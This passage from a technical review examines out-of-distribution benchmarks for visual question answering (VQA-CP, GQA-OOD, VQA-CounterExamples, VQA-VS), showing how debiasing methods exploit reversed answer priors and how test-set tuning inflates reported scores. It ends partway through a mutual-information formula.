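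Each cell gives accuracy in percent on held-out questions, then on test questions.

| Model | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prior, sampled | 37.62 / 10.44 | 70.10 / 25.87 | 32.79 / 9.27 | 10.55 / 2.57 |
| Inverse prior, sampled | 24.35 / 31.81 | 55.36 / 83.25 | 11.12 / 49.30 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| UpDn, unmodified | 64.73 / 38.82 | 79.45 / 42.98 | 49.59 / 12.18 | 55.66 / 43.95 |
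| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90 / 40.61 | 44.12 / 82.44 | 25.00 / 27.63 | 20.85 / 22.26 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 / 51.15 | 70.66 / 75.06 | 43.06 / 24.30 | 53.40 / 45.99 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 / 55.37 | 64.22 / 83.89 | 34.40 / 41.60 | 50.46 / 44.20 |

Masking the model's top answer raises its overall test score by almost two points, although the model has learned nothing new and its accuracy on held-out questions halves. Its test score on "other" questions also falls by half. The gain comes from yes/no and number questions, where the model's first choice was usually the misleading training answer.

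With λ = 12, the random-image regularizer gains 16.6 points on the test set and loses 10.5 on held-out in-domain questions. Almost none of the gain comes from "other" questions, which improve by only 0.25 points. With λ = 5, accuracy on "other" questions rises by about two points on the test set and falls by about two in-domain, which may reflect some real improvement in generalisation. But a researcher selecting by overall test score would choose λ = 12, because it scores 4.2 points higher than λ = 5, even though it scores 1.8 points lower on "other" test questions and 5.0 lower on held-out questions. Teney and colleagues deliberately followed this practice, which they criticise, and also chose the training epoch by test accuracy.

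Combining the inverse prior with a trained model could raise the overall score further. A simple classifier can predict from the question, with over 99% accuracy, whether the answer will be yes/no, a number or something else. The inverse prior could then answer the first two kinds of question and the trained model the rest. If the trained model is Learned-Mixin, which scores 46.97% on "other" questions, the combination would score about 58% overall, six points more than Learned-Mixin alone, while using the image for only about 56% of the questions.

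### Why retraining on VQA v2 hides the loss

Reversing a prior lowers in-domain accuracy substantially only if the prior is strong. In the 80/20 example, a guesser who switches from the training prior to the inverse prior drops from 68% to 32% on in-domain questions. If the training answers are half "yes" and half "no", the inverse prior is the same as the training prior, so the switch doesn't change accuracy. The balanced pairs in VQA v2 bring many yes/no question types close to this even split.

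The guessers' yes/no scores follow this pattern. On held-out VQA-CP questions, the inverse prior scores 14.7 points lower than the training prior. When Teney and colleagues computed both priors from VQA v2 and tested them there, the difference was 1.4 points. The random-image regularizer with λ = 12 scores 10.5 points lower overall than unmodified UpDn on the held-out questions, but 2.7 points lower on VQA v2 (57.24% against 59.93%). Anyone who checked for losses only on VQA v2 would conclude that the method gains 16.6 points under a shift and loses little without one.

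Retraining can hide some losses in accuracy, but not the loss from masking the top answer. This method reduces accuracy on VQA v2 from 59.93% to 31.84% because it discards the best answer no matter how balanced the training data are.

### Published methods beside the baselines

RUBi (2019) uses a question-only branch during training to adjust the loss so that questions easy to answer without the image count for less. "+H" marks the version of Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty. The table gives both methods' published scores as listed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*.

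| Method | VQA-CP v2 overall | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, unmodified | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 61.16 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.78 | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 | 63.26 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

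RUBi's entire gain over UpDn comes from yes/no and number questions, and its "other" score is slightly lower than UpDn's. Learned-Mixin+H beats UpDn by three points on "other" questions but by 30 on yes/no questions. The implementations differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The comparison includes no held-out score for either method, so there is no way to tell how much in-domain accuracy the VQA-CP-trained models had lost.

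The Learned-Mixin formula can produce the inverse prior without anyone intending it. Training fits the product of the main model's probabilities and the bias b raised to a power g. Given only the question, this product should match the training prior b, so the main model's probabilities must be proportional to b to the power 1 − g. At g = 1 they are uniform, and at g = 2 they are exactly the inverse prior. The entropy penalty, whose strength Clark and colleagues had tuned on the test set, tends to increase g. Adding the penalty doubled accuracy on number questions and lowered accuracy on VQA v2 by seven points, as one would expect if it had pushed the main model past a uniform distribution towards the inverse prior.

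Some methods did achieve gains that the inverse prior cannot explain, though these were far smaller than the headline improvements on the full test set. Teney and colleagues also list results for models trained and tested only on "other" questions, where guessing is useless. On these questions, unshuffling, which trains on several differently composed portions of the data, raised test accuracy from 43.33% to 48.06% and lost less than a point on held-out questions. Gradient supervision, which learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, gained about 1.4 points on both the test and held-out questions.

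### Grounding methods with irrelevant and random cues

Another group of methods trains the model to rely on the relevant parts of the image. Human Importance-Aware Network Tuning (HINT) uses maps of where people looked when they answered a question. It penalises the model if ranking image regions by their effect on its answer gives a different order from ranking them by their importance to people. Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) sorts regions into important and unimportant, partly using written explanations, and penalises the model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Both methods improved UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points, which both papers attributed to better grounding.

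Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this explanation by giving the methods bad cues. In one version they inverted the human importance scores, so the model learned to attend to irrelevant regions. In another they used fixed random scores, and in a third they drew new random scores in every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 training and test sets, averaged over five runs.

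| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The quality of the cues changed test accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In significance tests on 5,000 subsets of the test data, no version of HINT or SCR differed significantly from another version of the same method, but all of them differed significantly from UpDn. On about 90% of questions, a version with bad cues and the original were either both right or both wrong.

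All the versions lowered training accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the model forget the training prior. To test this, they devised a penalty that uses no image regions. It adds a second loss term whose target is zero for every answer, which penalizes confidence in any answer, right or wrong. The penalty raised test accuracy to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data and to 48.2% when applied to all of it.

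The full-data version's eight-point gain is puzzling because the two loss terms add up to twice the ordinary loss with every target score halved. A model that fitted the halved targets perfectly would rank the answers in the same order as one that fitted the original targets. The gain therefore probably depends on how training proceeds and when it stops, which makes the choice of stopping point even more important.

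Teney and colleagues noticed that human attention maps exist for only some of the training questions, and that the answers to these questions happen to be distributed more like those in the test set. HINT might gain simply from extra training on these questions, whatever cues it is given. This could help explain why bad cues worked as well as good ones, but it does not account for the zero-target penalty, which does not require such a subset.

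Human cues did improve grounding somewhat, though this could not be seen in the overall score. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three most relevant ones. By this measure, HINT and SCR did better with human cues than with bad ones, but only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded.

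Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend grounding methods. They point out that the image features given to a model often lack the object that the question asks about, so a grounding method may be training the model to rely on missing information. In their experiments, grounding methods were much more effective after they corrected for this. This result suggests that the methods can work under better conditions, which is compatible with Shrestha and colleagues' finding that the gains on VQA-CP were not evidence that the methods worked.

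### Advice for further use, and the scores since 2025

Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful and recommend a few changes in how researchers use it:

- Hold out a random 8,000 training questions and test the same trained model on these and on the test set. Retraining on VQA v2 is not an acceptable substitute.
- Base the analysis on "other" questions, where guessing hardly helps. Training on these questions alone is acceptable and roughly halves the training time.
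- Investigate where an improvement comes from, tune the baselines as carefully as the new method, and average small differences over several random seeds.

The last point also applies to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* itself. In the published reviews, one reviewer asked for some measure of statistical significance, yet the main table gives a single value per score. This matters little for differences of ten or forty points, but more for the two-point gains on "other" questions.

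Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly continue the old practices. Peng and Wei (2025), in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation*, train UpDn to imitate the outputs of an earlier debiased model, D-VQA, and claim 62.86%. They compare hyperparameter settings by accuracy on VQA-CP v2 and report no held-out score or variation between seeds. Their model beats its teacher by 0.95 points, and the audit advises several runs for a margin of that size. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* presents VDB, a method that uses separate bias models for yes/no, number and other questions. Its main text lists test scores between 41.41% and 59.98% for different weights of one loss term, and VDB uses the weight with the highest score.

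*QIRL* (2025) generates images that do not match the question and trains the model to recognise the mismatch. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) introduces IOG-VQA, which models relations between objects and trains against a generated bias. All four papers measure in-domain accuracy on VQA v2. Each cell in the table gives the VQA-CP v2 score, then the VQA v2 score, both with UpDn as the base model.

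| Method | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, unmodified | 39.94 / 63.48 | 42.46 / 81.18 | 11.93 / 42.14 | 45.09 / 55.66 |
| IOG-VQA | 60.23 / 63.93 | 89.14 / 82.95 | 42.66 / 43.67 | 50.43 / 55.86 |
| QIRL | 61.73 / 64.92 | 88.91 / 82.75 | 51.60 / 46.40 | 51.44 / 57.69 |
| VDB | 61.94 / 58.05 | 89.19 / 72.42 | 52.63 / 33.73 | 50.21 / 53.53 |
| Peng and Wei | 62.86 / 65.54 | 89.18 / 82.65 | 55.86 / 45.16 | 50.98 / 57.91 |

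Every specialised method in the table scores higher on yes/no questions under the shift than on VQA v2, with VDB gaining 17 points. There is no obvious reason for a model that answers from the image to improve when the usual answers change. The two test sets contain different questions, so the comparison is not exact, but reversing the prior would produce this pattern.

The earlier baselines also indicate how well a rule that ignores the image could do on yes/no test questions. When a question has two possible answers, the two random guessers' scores should have the same sum as the scores for always giving the common training answer and always giving the rarer one. The guessers' scores sum to 109.12. Always giving the common answer scored 19.36% in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, so always giving the rarer one should score about 90%. The four specialised methods all score about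 89%, which provides no evidence that they use the image on yes/no questions, though it does not prove that they ignore it.

VDB's number score suggests something similar. It is 41 points above UpDn's on VQA-CP v2 but eight points below it on VQA v2. The VDB paper discusses this drop more openly than most and criticises other researchers for leaving out their VQA v2 results. It attributes the drop partly to the training method, which reduces the training loss on frequent answers, so the model learns them less well.

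On "other" questions, the improvement over UpDn is about five or six points, and most of it had been achieved by 2020. According to the comparison in *QIRL*, MUTANT reached 61.72% overall and 50.78% on "other" questions that year. The best figures in the table above are about one point higher on each.

VDB's comparison also gives scores of 61.68% for the method in *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering via Prompt-Driven Geometric Harmonization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and 61.34% for the method in *Language‑Bias‑Resilient Visual Question Answering via Adaptive Multi‑Margin Collaborative Debiasing* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). *BayesVQA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) claims to outperform earlier methods under a distribution shift.

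Scores above 70% come from LXMERT, a larger model already trained on other images and text. With LXMERT, VDB reaches 71.72% overall and Peng and Wei's method 71.33%, but these similar scores hide large differences by question type. VDB leads by 13 points on yes/no questions and trails by seven (62.76% to 69.62%) on "other" questions, which are the hardest to guess.

Teney and colleagues built the random-image regularizer to show how easily a method could exploit the split, and they called their baselines useless in practice. The comparison tables for both QIRL and IOG-VQA nevertheless list it among the debiasing methods. The IOG-VQA table also puts the regularizer's VQA v2 results in the columns for VQA-CP v1, a dataset on which Teney and colleagues did not test it.

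*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, still describes drops on VQA-CP as a direct measure of shortcut learning and lists better grounding among the abilities the split tests. Some designers of debiasing methods are more critical. In *Enhanced Reasoning via Multimodal LLMs and Collaborative Inference*, Wen, Tan and colleagues (2025) write that existing methods typically assume knowledge of the OOD test set and use OOD samples to select the best model. Wen and Tan had worked on D-VQA, the teacher in Peng and Wei's experiments. The newer VQA-VS dataset addresses part of this problem by providing the validation set and in-domain test that VQA-CP lacks.

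## GQA-OOD and VQA-CounterExamples: choosing hard test questions and leaving training data alone

Researchers can test for reliance on a bias without re-splitting a dataset. They train a model on the original training data, then score it separately on anti-shortcut examples, which are test questions where the bias points to the wrong answer. The same trained model provides both this score and the ordinary one, so retraining on VQA v2 can no longer hide a drop in the ordinary score. The training data also keep natural regularities, such as most roses being red.

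GQA-OOD and VQA-CounterExamples both select hard test questions and leave the training data unchanged. GQA-OOD selects questions whose answers are rare among questions about the same kind of thing. VQA-CounterExamples selects questions on which simple rules, built from question words and objects in the image, all give the wrong answer.

### How GQA-OOD picks out rare answers

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) introduced GQA-OOD in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* They built it from GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million questions about real photographs. A program generated the questions from annotations of the objects, attributes and relations in each image, and each question has a single correct answer. The annotations also assign every question to a local group, defined by the kind of answer and the main object, such as the colours of roses. The question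 types in VQA-CP are much coarser, since "what color is the" covers both roses and violets. With local groups, "red" can be a common answer for one flower and rare for another.

Models train on GQA's usual training set, the balanced version, in which GQA's creators had already evened out the answers somewhat. Kervadec and colleagues changed only the evaluation data. They first looked for local groups with uneven answers, using normalised entropy:

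H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i in the group and d is the number of different answers. H is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer's share approaches 1. Kervadec and colleagues kept groups with H below 0.9, a threshold they chose empirically. A group with two answers is kept only if the more common one accounts for more than about 68% of the questions.

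Within each remaining group, an answer is rare, or in the "tail", if

nᵢ ≤ 1.2 × n̄

where nᵢ is the number of questions with answer i and n̄ is the average number of questions per answer. All other answers are frequent and form the "head".

Suppose a group contains 100 questions about the colour of fire hydrants:

| Answer | Questions | Subset |
|---|---|---|
| red | 60 | head |
| yellow | 22 | tail |
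| white | 10 | tail |
| blue | 6 | tail |
| green | 2 | tail |

Dividing the entropy, 1.117, by log 5, which is 1.609, gives H ≈ 0.69, so the group stays in the benchmark. The average answer has 20 questions, so the limit is 24. "Yellow" therefore counts as rare even though it is slightly more common than average.

Tail accuracy is accuracy on the questions with rare answers, and head accuracy is accuracy on the rest. The gap is their difference relative to the tail score, (head − tail) / tail. Four imaginary models would score as follows on the fire hydrants:

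| Model | Head | Tail | All | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "red" | 100% | 0% | 60% | undefined |
| Always answers "yellow" | 0% | 55% | 22% | −100% |
| Recognises the colour in 70% of images, answers "red" for the rest | 100% | 70% | 88% | 43% |
| Recognises the colour in 80% of images, is wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The second model shows that guessing can also raise tail accuracy if a model avoids the most common answer. This trick greatly improved scores on VQA-CP, but here it reduces the model's head accuracy to zero, which anyone reading the results would notice.

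GQA-OOD includes a shifted validation set, so researchers can tune on one set of questions with rare answers and test on another. The test questions come from GQA's test-dev set, a small evaluation set with public answers.

| Set | Questions | Local groups | Images | Head questions | Tail questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 51,045 | 3,849 | 9,406 | 33,882 | 17,163 |
| Test-dev | 2,796 | 471 | 388 | 1,733 | 1,063 |

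In their survey *Robust Visual Question Answering*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider the GQA-OOD test set too small. They give its size as 12,578 questions, but that is the size of GQA's whole test-dev set. The GQA-OOD test set is smaller, which strengthens their objection. It has 1,063 tail questions, so when accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about three percentage points in either direction.

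### Standard models on rare answers

Kervadec and colleagues tested two blind models and five that use the image. The table gives test-dev accuracy in percent.

| Model | All | Tail | Head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question prior (blind) | 21.6 | 17.8 | 24.1 | 35.4 |
| LSTM (blind) | 30.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 45.0 |
| UpDn | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 16.6 |
| BAN | 50.2 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 9.9 |
| MCAN | 50.8 | 46.5 | 53.4 | 14.8 |
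| MMN | 52.7 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 15.6 |
| LXMERT | 54.6 | 49.8 | 57.7 | 15.9 |

The blind models have by far the largest gaps, as expected if the gap reflects reliance on common answers. The question prior still gets 17.8% on rare answers, presumably because it uses GQA's broad "global" groups instead of local ones. For example, "white" might be the most common answer to colour questions overall but a rare answer to questions about the colour of fire hydrants.

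All five models that use the image score 5 to 8 points higher on frequent answers than on rare ones. The difference grew when Kervadec and colleagues lowered the factor of 1.2 in the tail rule, which limits the tail to rarer answers. At the strictest settings, tail accuracy was about 30 points below the overall score. LXMERT's mistakes were also the kind one would expect from a language prior. At the standard setting, it gave a frequent answer to 25% of the validation questions whose correct answer was rare. With a factor of 0.3, the share rose to 42%.

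### Debiasing methods lower both scores

Kervadec and colleagues then added RUBi, the product of experts and Learned-Mixin to UpDn, each of which had raised its score on VQA-CP. For the product of experts and Learned-Mixin, they computed the bias from the answer frequencies in each local group. They left out Learned-Mixin's entropy penalty because it lowered accuracy on GQA.

| Model | All | Tail | Head | Gap |
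|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 16.6 |
| with RUBi | 38.8 | 35.7 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| with RUBi, question-only branch kept at test time | 46.7 | 42.1 | 49.4 | 17.3 |
| with Learned-Mixin | 34.5 | 32.2 | 35.9 | 11.5 |
| with product of experts | 33.1 | 30.8 | 34.5 | 12.0 |

All three methods reduce the gap only because they lower head accuracy even more than tail accuracy, so the gap alone is a poor measure of progress. Learned-Mixin, for example, has a smaller gap than UpDn but scores ten points lower on rare answers.

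Keeping RUBi's question-only branch at test time restored UpDn's accuracy on both common and rare answers, so the branch had evidently learned something the main model needed for rare answers too.

The fine-grained groups may explain part of the damage from the product of experts and Learned-Mixin. GQA has more than 133,000 local groups, and many must contain few questions. In a small group, answer frequencies alone are nearly enough to predict the correct answer to each training question. A bias model built from them is therefore usually confident and right, so the main model receives almost no updates.

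Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested how the choice of groups affects such methods. They trained UpDn with five methods that need a bias label, and tried four different labels. Group upweighting gives more weight to examples from small groups, and GDRO minimises the loss on the worst group. LNL penalises the model if the bias label can be predicted from its internal features, and IRMv1 encourages features that predict the answer equally well in every group. RUBi received the label in place of the question. The table gives the mean of head and tail accuracy. UpDn without any of these methods scored 44.8%.

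| Method | Head or tail (2 groups) | Global group (115) | Answer (1,833) | Local group (133,328) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 43.3 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| GDRO | 46.9 | 10.8 | 28.6 | 19.4 |
| RUBi | 44.1 | 5.6 | – | 22.6 |
| LNL | 42.9 | 32.4 | – | 10.7 |
| IRMv1 | 47.2 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 33.8 |

The methods stay within about two points of UpDn with two groups, but all fall below it with more groups, most by a wide margin. The number of groups can't fully explain the drop, because RUBi and GDRO do worse with 115 groups than with 133,328.

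Two methods that need no bias label did slightly better than UpDn. Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong, scored 45.1%, and spectral decoupling, which penalizes the size of the model's outputs, scored 46.9%. Shrestha and colleagues ran each model only once on GQA-OOD. Kervadec and colleagues found that UpDn's scores had a standard deviation of about one point between runs, so a two-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

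The large losses with RUBi may also depend on the implementation. When Ma and colleagues added RUBi to UpDn, tail accuracy on the validation set barely changed, from 42.62% to 42.24%. They also tested CF, a method that estimates the effect of the question alone on the answer and subtracts it. CF raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 from 38.04% to 54.02% but lowered its tail accuracy on GQA-OOD to 41.11%. A variant of CF raised tail accuracy by 1.6 points with UpDn but lowered it by 6.6 points with SMRL, another base model. That 1.6-point increase, the only gain in tail accuracy among these results, is much smaller than the gains on VQA-CP.

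### Mining rules that combine words and objects

GQA-OOD groups questions by what they ask, so it can expose a language prior but not a shortcut that also uses the image. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2 for shortcuts that use both the question and the image. For example, a model might answer "tennis" whenever the question mentions a sport and the image contains a racket, whether or not that answers the question.

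They found such rules in four steps:

1. Run an object detector on each training image and represent the example as a set of question words, detected objects and the answer. The detector has 1,600 labels, and there are about 13,000 question words and 3,000 answers.
2. Search for combinations that occur in at least 0.0021% of the roughly 413,000 training examples, or about eight of them.
3. Turn each combination that includes an answer into a rule, which gives that answer whenever the other elements are present.
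4. Remove rules that are right on less than 30% of the training examples they match. If several rules have the same conditions, keep only the most accurate. Also remove a rule if a simpler one with fewer conditions gives the same answer more accurately.

A rule's support is the number of examples it matches, and its confidence is the share of those examples on which it is right. Dancette and colleagues chose the thresholds for both by combining the rules into a classifier and measuring its accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set.

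The tennis rule requires the words "what" and "sport" in the question and a detected racket in the image. It matches 667 training examples and is right on 654 of them, a confidence of 98.05%. It is just as reliable on the validation set, where it is right on 288 of 291 examples. One of the exceptions is the question "What sport field is in the background?", asked about an image with a racket, where the correct answer is "soccer".

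The procedure produced about 1.12 million rules. Roughly 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects and a million use both. Many overlap, because adding a word such as "these" to a rule's conditions makes it a different rule.

Dancette and colleagues used the rules to sort the 214,354 validation questions. A question belongs to the Counterexamples subset if at least one rule matches it and every matching rule is wrong. It belongs to the Easy subset if any matching rule is right. The soccer question is a counterexample because no rule led to "soccer". If a rule had answered "soccer" whenever a question contained "field" and "background", the question would have been in the Easy subset, even though the tennis rule is wrong about it.

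| Subset | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 63,298 | 29.5% |
| Easy | 147,681 | 68.9% |
| No matching rule (left out) | 3,375 | 1.6% |

VQA-CounterExamples has no separate validation set selected in the same way. Its test questions come from the VQA v2 validation set, so researchers who tune a model on that set are tuning on test data, which is the main fault of work on VQA-CP.

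### Scores on the two subsets

To measure how well the rules work alone, Dancette and colleagues kept the most confident correct rule for each training example, which left 115,718 rules. Their classifier answers a new question by taking a vote among the matching rules, weighted by confidence. It scores 42.26% on the full validation set, nearly as much as a blind neural network. It scores zero on Counterexamples by construction, and only 61.13% on Easy questions because rules that predict wrong answers often outweigh the correct rule.

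| Model | All | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 |
| Image only | 23.70 | 1.58 | 33.58 |
| Question only | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 |
| SAN | 55.61 | 26.64 | 68.45 |
| UpDn | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |

The four models that use both the question and the image score 29 to 31 points lower on Counterexamples than on the full set. UpDn and BLOCK have almost the same overall accuracy, but BLOCK is a point better on Easy questions and a point worse on Counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues suggest that BLOCK's more elaborate way of combining question and image is better at picking up shortcuts. This is only a possibility, because the difference is small and there is only one score per model.

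Comparing individual predictions gives more direct evidence. One rule answers "surfing" if the question contains "doing" and the detector finds a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matches 55 validation questions and is right on 48. UpDn and ViLBERT answered "surfing" to all 55, including the seven where that was wrong. The blind model did so for only 23.6%, which indicates that the other two were using the image. Dancette and colleagues picked this rule and ten others because these rules matched the models' predictions most closely, so the examples show that models behave like some of the rules, but not how often they do.

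### Do the methods fail because the shortcuts use the image?

Dancette and colleagues also retrained UpDn on VQA v2 with seven debiasing methods. The table shows each method's change in accuracy from plain UpDn, in percentage points. The last column gives the change on VQA-CP v2, where plain UpDn scored 39.74%.

| Method | All | Counterexamples | Easy | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.66 | +4.49 |
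| Learned-Mixin+H with RMFE | −2.56 | −0.77 | −3.37 | +14.81 |
| Zero-target penalty | −0.56 | −0.65 | −0.51 | +8.76 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | −2.37 | +0.35 | −3.57 | +12.31 |
| LfF | +0.05 | +0.36 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Learned-Mixin+H with CSS | −9.97 | +0.45 | −14.61 | +19.21 |
| Random-image regularizer | −0.18 | +0.50 | −0.48 | +15.63 |

RMFE encourages a model to use both the question and the image, and CSS creates extra training examples by masking important words or objects. CSS improved accuracy on VQA-CP the most, but it lowered accuracy on Easy questions by 14.6 points and raised it on Counterexamples by less than half a point. LfF was the only method that did not reduce overall accuracy, and also the only one that did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP.

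Dancette and colleagues conclude that methods built for question bias do little against shortcuts that involve the image. Their results are consistent with this, but the counterexamples differ from VQA-CP in both the kind of shortcut they target and the data the models trained on. The balanced pairs in VQA v2 had already weakened the language prior, and the usual answers do not reverse at test time. A method that gained on VQA-CP by reversing the prior would therefore lose that advantage here, whatever the shortcut was. Dancette and colleagues make this point about the data themselves.

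GQA-OOD helps to separate the two explanations. Its rare answers conflict with a bias in the question alone, which is the kind of bias RUBi and Learned-Mixin were designed to counter, but the methods still did not help. They can therefore fail even when the shortcut does not use the image. They seem to fail whenever the training data keep their natural distribution.

The results on VQA v1, which has a stronger language prior than v2, support the same conclusion. Learned-Mixin+H gained 1.09 points on counterexamples, about three times as much as on v2, but lost 5.19 on easy questions. RUBi lost 7.84 points on counterexamples. A better test of the claim would compare questions on which only word rules fail with questions on which only combined rules fail, but Dancette and colleagues report one score for all counterexamples.

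### Are the selected questions simply harder?

Both designs choose test questions by their answers, and questions with unusual answers may be difficult for other reasons. The object might be small or partly hidden, the wording might be ambiguous, or the recorded answer might be wrong. Even a model that never guessed could therefore score lower on them.

Wrong labels are a particular concern because this kind of selection concentrates them, and more so when the rule is more reliable. Suppose the tennis rule matches 1,000 questions and tennis is the sport in 970 of them. If the recorded answer is wrong for 1% of those 970, about 10 false counterexamples join the 30 genuine ones. A model that answered every question correctly would be marked right on about 99% of the questions but only 75% of the counterexamples.

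Dancette and colleagues checked some of the counterexamples by hand and judged only a minority to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous, though they give no figures. They also found errors by the object detector. In one image, it mistook a scooter for a skateboard, so a rule for skateboarding matched even though there was no skateboard. UpDn relies on the same type of detector, so a wrong answer to such a question could come from a recognition error rather than a shortcut.

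To check how much detection errors mattered, they repeated the mining with objects labelled by people. UpDn scored 37.77% on the new Counterexamples subset, almost four points more than before, and 77.52% on the new Easy subset. The difference between the subsets shrank from about 43 points to 40. The comparison is approximate because the human labels left about 15,000 questions without a matching rule, instead of 3,375. Still, detection errors seem to explain little of the difference.

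The mix of questions matters more. Most yes/no questions are in the Easy subset, and most questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" are in Counterexamples. We can estimate the effect from the UpDn scores in the previous section, taking 38% of VQA v2 validation questions as yes/no. UpDn scores about 81% on yes/no questions and averages 53% on the rest. Even if Counterexamples had no yes/no questions, the change in mix would account for only about 11 of the 30 points UpDn loses.

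GQA-OOD has a similar problem. It keeps only groups of questions with uneven answers, and because yes/no questions and questions that offer two options are easier to balance, a larger share of the remaining questions are open. LXMERT scores 59.6% on all of GQA's test-dev questions, 54.6% on those in GQA-OOD and 49.8% on those with rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues describe this as a loss of about ten points, but half of it comes from the choice of groups rather than the rarity of the answers. Comparing head and tail is fairer because both come from the same groups.

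Kervadec and colleagues also simulated perfect vision by giving a model the annotated objects, attributes and relations instead of the image. Its accuracy hardly fell as they narrowed the tail to rarer answers, so questions with rare answers apparently do not require harder reasoning. The model had trained on the same biased answers as the others, which suggests that models fall back on common answers mainly when their visual recognition is poor. The experiment cannot rule out that rare objects are harder to recognise, since the annotations remove that difficulty.

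It cannot detect wrong or ambiguous labels either, because the questions come from the same annotations that the model takes as input. For the question "What is the man on?", the annotations favour "bridge", which is the labelled correct answer and the one the perfect-vision model gave. Five of the models without perfect vision answered "bicycle" and two answered "bike", which were also reasonable answers if the man was cycling across the bridge.

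Another experiment controls for question difficulty by comparing models on the same questions. Kervadec and colleagues trained one copy of UpDn on the balanced GQA data and others on equally large portions of the original, more biased data. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% for the balanced data and 59.8% on average for the biased data. The gap was wider on rare answers (45.4% against 41.9%) and widest on the very rarest (24.6% against 18.3%). But the biased data contain fewer examples of rare answers, so the models trained on them may have been worse at recognising those answers as well as more prone to guessing.

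Neither paper reports how well people do on the selected questions. If people also scored much lower on rare answers or counterexamples, part of the models' drop in accuracy would come from the questions and their labels.

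## VQA-VS: several shortcuts, a validation set and an in-domain test

VQA-VS (VQA considering Varying Shortcuts) is a 2022 re-split of VQA v2 with nine OOD test sets, each for a different shortcut. Qingyi Si, Fandong Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* to correct three faults of VQA-CP. VQA-CP shifts the answer distribution only by question type, so a model can do well on it while relying on another shortcut. It also lacks a validation set and an in-domain test for the same trained model, as Teney and colleagues had already pointed out. Like GQA-OOD, VQA-VS keeps the natural answer distribution in its training data and builds its OOD tests from test questions with rare answers.

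### The nine shortcuts

Four of the shortcuts use only the question, two use only the image and three use both. One question in the dataset asks for the type of material in the wall behind a bed, and its image also contains a chair. The table shows which elements represent this question under each shortcut.

| Shortcut | Elements for the wall question |
|---|---|
| Question type | "what type of" |
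| Keyword | "material" |
| Two keywords | "material", "wall" |
| Type and keyword | "what type of", "material" |
| Object | chair |
| Two objects | chair, bed |
| Type and object | "what type of", chair |
| Keyword and object | "material", chair |
| Type, keyword and object | "what type of", "material", chair |

A shortcut links such elements to an answer. Besides learning the familiar link from "what sport" to "tennis", a model might learn to answer "green" to any question containing "grass", or "yellow" whenever "what color" and "banana" occur together. A model that relied on the last combination in the table might answer the question about the wall with the material chairs are usually made of.

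### Choosing the keyword and the object

The question type comes from the original annotations. To find the keyword, the designers remove the words of the question type and score each remaining word w by its association with the correct answer a:

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K) ]

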